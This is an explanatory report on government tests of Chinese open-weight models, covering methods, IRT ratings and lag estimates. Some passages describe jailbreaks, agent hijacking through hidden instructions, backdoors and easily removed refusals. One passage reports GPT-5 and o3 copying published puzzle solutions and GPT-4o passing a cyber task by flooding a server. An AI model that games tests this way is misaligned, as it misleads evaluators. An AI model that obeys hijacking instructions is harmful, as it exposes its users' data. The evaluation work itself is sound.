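# Government evaluation of Chinese open-weight AI models and cross-border trust in the results

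## What are Chinese open-weight models, and why do governments test them?

Chinese open-weight models are AI models that companies in China train and publish for anyone to download, run and alter. The best known come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Since September 2025, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have tested such models and published their findings. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed in October 2026.

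The companies publish their models' weights. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, and its weights are the numbers that determine each prediction. Training adjusts these numbers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Closed-weight models, including the leading ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send requests to the models.

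An open-weight model is one whose weights are published. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data, but most models that people call open come without the data. Most Chinese labs publish their weights, with state support, while the top American labs mostly keep theirs private, though OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real strategic preference or an adaptation to US limits on chip exports.

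### Three ways to use the same model

The simplest way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own app or service. Someone who uses the Kimi assistant sends every question and uploaded file to Moonshot, a company subject to Chinese law, so the worry about data going to China applies to this kind of use. The developer also keeps control of the model and can block requests, ban accounts or replace the model with a newer version.

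With third-party hosting, another company downloads the weights and sells access to the model. For example, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* is a catalogue page for a Moonshot model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The user's data then goes to the host, so users concerned about privacy have to decide whether they trust that host, wherever it is.

Self-hosting means running a downloaded copy on one's own or rented machines, so no data goes to the developer. Large models need powerful hardware. The chips on NVIDIA's list for the Moonshot model are all data-centre products, and a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, several times the memory of one such chip. Users can rent this hardware instead of buying it. CAISI (2026) self-hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips for its own tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*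 lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with the freedom to adapt a model and the assurance that its provider can't change or withdraw it.

Changing the host doesn't address the second worry, the model's own behaviour. If a model gives slanted answers about Taiwan or follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document, the cause is in the weights, so every copy of the model has the same problem unless someone retrains it. The same is true of a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that the developer or someone else has built in and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. NVIDIA's page lists Moonshot's methods for collecting and labelling its training data as "undisclosed", so a buyer can't rule out these problems by looking up how the model was trained. Weights are only numbers and can't open a network connection, but people increasingly use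 models as agents, programs that read email, browse the web and run commands on a user's behalf. A self-hosted agent with internet access can leak data if its model misbehaves.

The third worry, misuse by others, begins when the developer publishes the weights, whatever route the user takes. A bank that has never used a Chinese model is as exposed as any other to a criminal who runs one privately. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

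Closed-weight developers limit misuse with two kinds of safeguard. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the model, such as declining to write malware. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that a host places around the model. A download contains only the model-level kind, and UK AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. It adds that nobody can recall the copies once a model is released. CAISI (2026) similarly warned in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that a self-hoster can get around the model's safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts. Loose safeguards are sometimes useful. Axios reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach after American models had declined to help.

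Testing downloaded weights can help evaluators assess the second and third worries, but it can't show what a developer's app does with the files people upload, which depends on servers, contracts and law.

### The developers and their reach

DeepSeek made Chinese models famous in January 2025 with R1, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% by that September. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and the assistant of the same name. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and TechInformed reports that it later released the weights under a custom licence. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, the name it still uses in China. According to CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2, Z.ai has released its GLM models since 2021 and in January 2026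 became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family.

It is hard to know how many people use these models, partly because each available count covers a different way of getting them. AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 930,000 downloads of the developer's own app, Kimi, in the week after K3 came out, about 86,000 of them in the United States. The same article notes that the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives programmers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese over a month in mid-2026. Luong counted over 100,000 derivatives (modified versions) of Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026. None of these figures measures market share, since OpenRouter is one platform, a derivative may have no users, and nobody can count private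 copies. Still, it is clear enough that use is growing and that low cost is the main reason. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told reporters that it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, and an executive in North Carolina told AsiaOne that most people simply need "something good enough".

### The evaluators

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes an executive order from President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, and NIST's page for the centre is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre published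 all its evaluations of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

CAISI's mandate to test Chinese models comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued in July 2025. The plan requires CAISI to study frontier models (the most capable of their time) from China and publish its evaluations. CAISI lists its tasks as assessing what American and "adversary" systems can do, how widely foreign systems have spread, where the international competition stands, and what security flaws or "malign foreign influence" might come with using an adversary's models. NIST's current page also lists backdoors and other covert behaviour. CAISI cannot make developers cooperate, and its agreements with companies are voluntary, but it can test models with published weights without an agreement.

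UK AISI, which has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, gives a different reason for its interest in open-weight models. Abilities that appear first in closed models turn up some months later in models that anyone can run without safeguards, and UK AISI wants to know how long this delay gives defenders to prepare. Japan's AI safety institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, proposes that companies use such evaluation results when deciding which software flaws to fix first, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

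### What they have tested

Most of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be compared. CAISI used 19 of them in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, some public and some it built itself. Security tests cover two kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user words a prompt so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction. In agent hijacking, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. For example, an agent sorting the user's inbox might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords, and follow them.

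The evaluations began with three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, within weeks of its release. In July 2026 it worked with UK AISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's latest evaluation, of GLM-5.3, dates from 17 September, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

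| Published | Evaluator | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| Late 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability in five fields, cost |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber |
| 17 July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Capability, safeguards, hijacking |
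| 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Cyber (preliminary) |
| 17 September 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber |
| 2 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.2 | Writing attack code |
| 30 October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | Writing attack code |

NIST's news list for the centre has two entries newer than the one on GLM-5.3, and neither is about a Chinese model. UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has none about a Chinese model after the one on Kimi K3.

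The evaluators have become much faster. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1 eight months after the model's release. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after release, before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The evaluators have also narrowed their scope, and every report after the one on GLM-5.2 covers only cyberattack ability. None of these bodies has published a separate evaluation of a Qwen model, despite the many models derived from Qwen. UK AISI says it picked models likely to lead the open-weight field in cyber ability. That makes sense for a body worried about misuse, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know whether the popular model it already runs is safe to build on.

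### The trust question

Readers have obvious reasons to doubt what CAISI publishes about Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply with controlled technology, so the same department restricts the company and evaluates its models. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Slides from March 2026 list shaping the international environment "to support the adoption of U.S. AI" as one of the centre's focus areas (NIST, 2026), so CAISI has something to gain when a Chinese model does badly.

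The American and Chinese governments also disagree about how the Chinese models were made. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 that way. But some American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, accuse Chinese startups of distilling American models without permission. Beijing calls the charge groundless. AsiaOne reports that on 22 July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using covert, though not necessarily illegal, methods to draw on an Anthropic model in building Kimi K3. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of K3 the next day. The timing doesn't show that the accusation influenced the tests, but Beijing could easily suspect that it did.

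A motive to skew a result doesn't make the result wrong, however, and an evaluator without one can still make serious mistakes. Japan's institute at first scored GLM-5.3 below its predecessor. It then found that the model had never submitted its work for scoring on most tasks. After the institute changed its test settings, the ranking reversed, according to 日本時事新聞. The institute caught the mistake by checking its run records, which outsiders can rarely do with someone else's test. But anyone with the hardware can download the same weights and try to repeat a result, which no one can do with a closed model.

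A ministry in Jakarta or a hospital in São Paulo that is deciding whether to build on GLM or Qwen probably can't run tests like these itself. It has the developer's own figures and the findings of a government that is competing with the developer's country. Since it shares neither side's interests, it needs to know how far it can trust those findings, and what the evaluators would have to disclose, or let others repeat, before a second government could reasonably rely on them.

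## How does a government test a model without its developer's help?

CAISI needed nothing from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 except the files the company had already put online. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its tests on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method in an appendix. CAISI had followed nearly the same steps with DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. Some seemingly minor choices in the method can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

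### Getting the model to run properly

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It sent no questions to Z.ai's service or any other company that hosts the model. One advantage is that downloaded weights stay the same, so CAISI knows exactly which model it tested. A company can change the model behind an online service without telling anyone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of up to 192 models, describes a way to detect such changes from unexpected patterns in the answers.

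CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision, which is how many digits the computer stores for each weight. The full version of GLM-5.2 uses a 16-bit format, FP16, which takes two bytes per weight. The FP8 version takes one byte, so it needs half the memory but loses some precision to rounding. CAISI picked FP8 because, based on a listing on OpenRouter, Z.ai itself seems to serve that version to its users.

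CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for the remaining settings, including how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how much text the model can take in at once, and how long it may reason before answering, which CAISI set to the maximum. On the maths tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai's documentation that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, so an evaluator who had skipped the documentation would have understated the model's ability.

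A model can also run badly without anyone noticing, for instance because of a fault in the software that serves it. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American school maths competition. The matching scores also suggested that the FP8 rounding had done little harm. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI repeated only GPQA-Diamond.

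I would call this a sensible check but a coarse one.

The standard error on GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score is 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by three points could easily go unnoticed. Both tests also consist of short questions, and a model can do well on those in a setup that badly impairs it on long tasks that require tools. Japan's institute ran into this kind of trouble when GLM-5.3 kept failing to submit its work. Two of the three widest gaps between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are on long tasks that require tools.

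The whole procedure depends on the weights being published. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, and they said the model's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

### The agent and its budget

CAISI can test a model on short-answer questions by asking them and marking the replies. But to repair a program, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. CAISI used the standard ReAct agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing toolkit. In a ReAct loop, the model writes its reasoning, takes an action and receives the result, then repeats these steps until it submits an answer or runs out of budget.

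Evaluators give every model the same scaffold because a good scaffold can raise a mediocre model's score. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated the size of this effect from public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. Among systems whose model and scaffold also appeared in other systems, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. These shares are rough, since only ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped enough to compare.

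Because results depend on the pairing of model and scaffold, a shared scaffold can still favour some models over others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's agent, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent and 38–39% in two other scaffolds. Nobody has shown that Inspect's agent suits American models better than Chinese ones, but using it for every model doesn't rule that out. Scaffold differences also make CAISI's figures hard to compare with those of other evaluators. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower, which it says is probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

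Results also depend on how much time evaluators spend on each model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, spent about one working day on each of several DeepSeek and Qwen models, trying to get their best performance. It warned that a different scaffold might have worked much better.

The budget sets how much a model may read and write before the test ends. The unit is the token, a word or piece of a word. Since an agent rereads its history at every step, a plain count would mostly measure rereading, so CAISI uses a weighted sum:

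weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million different ones, or 10 million counting rereading. The output counts in full, the unique input adds 230,000, and the total input adds another 200,000, which makes 630,000. That is within the 1 million that CAISI allows on PortBench, its own programming test, but over the 500,000 it allows on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent would run out before finishing.

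The token weights appear to approximate cost. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges a sixth as much for new input as for output, and a sixtieth as much for input that it has recently processed and stored. But a token limit doesn't account for differences in price between models. If CAISI had set the limit in dollars, a cheaper model could have worked for longer than a more expensive one.

The token budget a test needs depends on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, gave OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger budgets than usual. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.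 On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. With the mix of tokens in the example above, CAISI's 1 million weighted tokens equal about 16 million unweighted ones, so its scores on hacking puzzles are probably below what the same models could reach.

It is less clear which country's models the resulting error favors. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models score higher at large token budgets, where they solve harder tasks. If the leading American models differ from Chinese ones in the same way, a tight limit lowers the American scores most and makes the Chinese models look closer than they are. But a Chinese model that can solve a task and needs more tokens to do it would look further behind than it is. The study included no Chinese models, so it can't show which effect is larger. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across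 a range of budgets instead of at a single one, which would let readers see how the gap changes with the budget.

### Public and held-out tests

A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. When CAISI searched its own records in 2025, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had fetched published solutions to hacking puzzles and copied the answers.

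Automatic grading has loopholes as well. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by using a specific software flaw. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted that. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks. The successful cases that CAISI names all involve American models, so if cheating inflated any scores in those older tests, it would have been those of American models.

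A held-out benchmark keeps its questions private so that they don't leak into a model's training data. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of them. In PortBench, the agent must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. CAISI used its "semi-private" set, which isn't public, though a few outside parties may have seen it.

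These are some of CAISI's results for V4 and three American models, in per cent except for the last row:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| FrontierScience (public) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public maths) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
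| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

V4 is 5 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the public programming test, SWE-bench Verified, and 16 points behind on the held-out one, PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that test is harder and separates models that score close together on SWE-bench Verified. This is a simpler explanation than DeepSeek having trained on the public questions, and it fits the score of GPT-5.4 mini, which falls just as far as V4's between the two tests, from 73 to 41. Leaked questions can't have inflated a held-out score, but a low held-out score is weak evidence that a leak inflated scores on other tests.

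Keeping PortBench's tests secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are reasonable or running them on the same weights. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

The protection of test questions is also uneven. CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own machines, where DeepSeek and Z.ai can't see the questions, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so it has to send the questions outside its own systems.

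### From scores to a single rating

In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported capability separately for each benchmark. Its 2026 evaluations combine the benchmarks into one rating using item response theory (IRT), a method from school and university testing. IRT estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together, since a student who answers questions that most others miss is probably strong, and a question that strong students miss is probably hard. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

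It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty and 0 as ability falls further below it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models, which don't all have to take the same tests. V4, for example, attempted only some of the puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking benchmark, and CAISI used these estimates to predict that it would score 32% on the full set.

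The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI presents ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds:

odds of A / odds of B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

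GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and V4 has 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. If V4 solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 succeeds nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a difference few users would notice.

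All of this assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, and CAISI's own results cast some doubt on that. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4, so it should be more likely to solve every task. It leads clearly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but V4 scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and all three maths tests. V4's leads are small enough to be partly luck, though the rating implies that Opus should have been ahead. V4 seems level with Opus in maths and science and well behind it in long practical tasks and abstract puzzles.

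*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that one-dimensional IRT needs careful checks that a single ability drives the answers. One such check follows from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). Under the Rasch model, success on any task should correlate with success on every other, so a task that breaks this pattern is probably faulty. CAISI says it chose its statistical model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but does not publish the figures behind that judgement in either report.

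When a rating combines several abilities, it depends on how much weight each one gets. For V4, CAISI gave equal weight to five fields and, within each field, to each benchmark. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test in the published results, so it seems to have counted for as much as all the maths tests together. The GLM-5.2 assessment two months later lists no abstract-reasoning test and adds ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code. The two "overall" ratings therefore measure somewhat different things, and a difference between them may not reflect progress alone.

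CAISI's use of the simplest IRT model is probably a smaller worry. A two-parameter version also lets tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. When Bulut fitted both versions to SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter one fitted better, but the ability estimates were almost identical (correlation 0.995). However, Bulut used a single benchmark with 166 runs, while CAISI had 35 models across 15 or 16 benchmarks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that some common ways of fitting IRT models give unreliable rankings when there are few AI models or their abilities are unevenly spread. CAISI doesn't name its fitting method in either report, so it is hard to know how far this finding applies.

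None of this makes plain averages a better choice. In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models because they help evaluators quantify uncertainty and see which questions are hard. But the margin of 28 points covers only the uncertainty within CAISI's model, not how the result might change with other benchmarks or weights.

### Reading a lag off the chart

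To convert ratings into a lag in months, CAISI plots each model's rating against its release date. It keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason before answering. It then fits one straight line to the American models and another to the Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines.

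It can also be worked out for a single model. If the American line is R = a + bt, with t in months, it reaches a rating R at time (R − a)/b. For a Chinese model with that rating, released at time t₀,

lag = t₀ − (R − a)/b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American line rises by 50 points a month and passed 800 in August 2025. A Chinese model that scores 800 in April 2026 is then eight months behind. Errors in the rating convert to months at the same rate, so a margin of 28 points equals about half a month, while a change of weights that moved the model by 100 points would shift the estimated lag by two months.

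CAISI published a lag of about eight months for V4 and named GPT-5, from August 2025, as the closest American match. For GLM-5.2, it named the matching models but gave no figure in months, and it based the match in cyber ability on a separate fit that used only cyber tests. Others compare different groups. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares open-weight models with closed-weight ones, regardless of country.

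The straight line is also an assumption. If American progress has sped up since o1, a straight line will run above the actual models in the middle of the period and pass a given rating too early, which makes the lag look longer than it was. CAISI draws a 95% confidence band around each line, but the band only shows which straight lines are plausible and doesn't test whether progress was linear. If the two lines have different slopes, the lag also varies depending on where it is measured.

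A rating can also rest on little evidence. Kimi K3's came from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment published six days later. The two bodies didn't explain the difference, which could be due to chance or a change in the setup.

### Which version of each model CAISI tests

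Downloaded weights come without system-level safeguards, so CAISI has to decide whether to leave those safeguards on in the American models. The choice depends on what it wants to measure.

| | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| How CAISI runs them | Through online services | On its own cloud servers |
| Capability tests | System-level safeguards off | No system-level safeguards |
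| Hijacking and safeguard tests | System-level safeguards on, as for the public | No system-level safeguards, as when self-hosted |

In the capability tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, so that a blocked request wouldn't look like a lack of skill. The public can't get these versions, so CAISI needed help from the American developers, though it needed none from the Chinese ones. Every model kept its trained-in refusals, and CAISI didn't test any copies with those refusals removed, so a model that declines part of a test can still score below its real ability.

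CAISI used ExploitBench to test both capabilities and safeguards. For capabilities, it measured how powerful an attack each model could build with the outer safeguards off. For safeguards, it switched them on, gave the models ten tasks, and counted how many messages passed, up to a limit of 300, before the model stopped helping or its filters blocked it.

The safeguard results therefore compare American products with Chinese model weights alone. This is useful to a company that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself without adding safeguards, though it may not be a fair way to compare developers. It is less useful to someone using Z.ai's own app, which may have filters that CAISI never tested. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, or through other hosts, could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

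## How far behind the American frontier are the models?

CAISI has published general capability results for four leading Chinese models, from DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025 to GLM-5.2 in July 2026. American models led overall each time, but the size of the lead is much less certain. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months, and much of that spread comes from choices about which tests to count and how to convert scores into months.

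### Four evaluations in ten months

In September 2025 CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. A score table that CAISI published that December, in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how uneven the gap was (figures in per cent):

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
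|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

On general knowledge V3.1 was about a point behind the leaders. On CVE-Bench it was 30 points behind.

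CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in cyber and maths. That description fits software better, where the score rose by about one point. In cyber, the CVE-Bench score rose by 14 points, and the score on each maths test rose by about 7. Kimi finished slightly ahead of GPT-5 on SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford competition for school students, but it was well short of the American models on tasks that require a model to work as an agent.

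In May 2026 CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months between release dates.

The scores offer little evidence that China made up two months in one spring. GLM-5.2 and V4 are within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI lists both Chinese models, and V4 is slightly ahead on PortBench, the held-out programming test. Only the hacking puzzles show a larger gain, from 32% to 39%, and the V4 figure there is an estimate. Some of the apparent catching up probably comes from a change in the tests, because CAISI had in the meantime dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

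### Two months or eight

According to CAISI, the benchmark results DeepSeek published with V4 suggested that the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old at the time. But CAISI's own tests put V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, they scored 44% and 78%. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since no model can lead by more than 10 points when the other scores 90%. The six-point gap on GPQA-Diamond is also more significant than it looks, because V4 got about two and a half times as many questions wrong as GPT-5.5. Still, that gap is only about twice its standard error, while the PortBench gap is nearly six times its own. A developer can therefore suggest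 near-parity with accurate scores by mostly reporting tests like GPQA-Diamond.

Opus 4.6 is a better comparison than GPT-5.5 for this dispute because it is one of the models that V4 supposedly equals. V4 matched or beat it in science and maths, but trailed by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, 14 on the hacking puzzles, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Taken alone, CAISI's science and maths results roughly support DeepSeek's two-month figure. The eight-month figure comes from software, cyber and abstract reasoning, three of CAISI's five fields.

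CAISI's presentation suggests that DeepSeek reported its results selectively. In CAISI's chart, V4 looks level on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose but falls behind on three that DeepSeek left out. The suggestion is plausible, since companies don't usually advertise their worst results. But DeepSeek could hardly have reported results on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The second half of the chart is selective too, because it shows only tests on which V4 lags. CAISI's complete table is better evidence than the chart because it draws on a list of tests fixed in advance.

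An outside estimate also suggests that DeepSeek's selection of tests doesn't explain the whole difference. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems. V4 matched Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the index and was 2.2 months behind, almost exactly what DeepSeek's figures imply. The index may share public tests with DeepSeek's list, so the agreement may not be fully independent, but DeepSeek didn't choose the index's mix of tests.

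Leaked test questions would explain why V4 does worse on private tests. So would hillclimbing, a milder practice in which a developer keeps adjusting a model until its scores on well-known benchmarks go up. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks more aggressive hillclimbing is a plausible reason. The evidence for either explanation is weak for V4, because it trails Opus 4.6 by nearly as much on the hacking puzzles, which come from a public benchmark, as it does on PortBench.

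GPT-5.4 mini's score falls as far as V4's from the public programming test to the private one. The two models are also within seven points of each other on all eight tests for which both have scores, and both are good at exam questions but much weaker at long practical tasks. Both seem to lack whatever makes the largest American models good at sustained work, which looks like a likelier explanation than a trick peculiar to Chinese labs. Training could be part of the difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A lab whose models mostly run on other people's machines gets much less of that feedback.

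Differences in test setup probably also explain some of the gap. The token limit and the scaffold matter most on agent tasks, which make up three of the four tests where V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points or more. CAISI used only short science questions to check that it was running V4 properly. But the fourth test, ARC-AGI-2, consists of self-contained puzzles, so a poor scaffold is unlikely to explain V4's 17-point deficit there.

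The most likely explanation is that V4's abilities are uneven, and that DeepSeek and CAISI gave more weight to different ones. A firm that wants a model to answer technical questions can reasonably treat V4 as a couple of months behind, but one that wants an agent to rewrite its software should take the longer estimate more seriously.

The same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months, since Opus 4.7 came out in mid-April. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI concluded that it was significantly weaker there than even Opus 4.6. This time the gap was also wide on the public test, SWE-bench Verified, at 75% against 87%. Leaked questions can't explain a low score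 on the public test, so the difference in setup is a stronger candidate here. Z.ai had limited its claim to "under similar token consumption".

### Other ways to count the months

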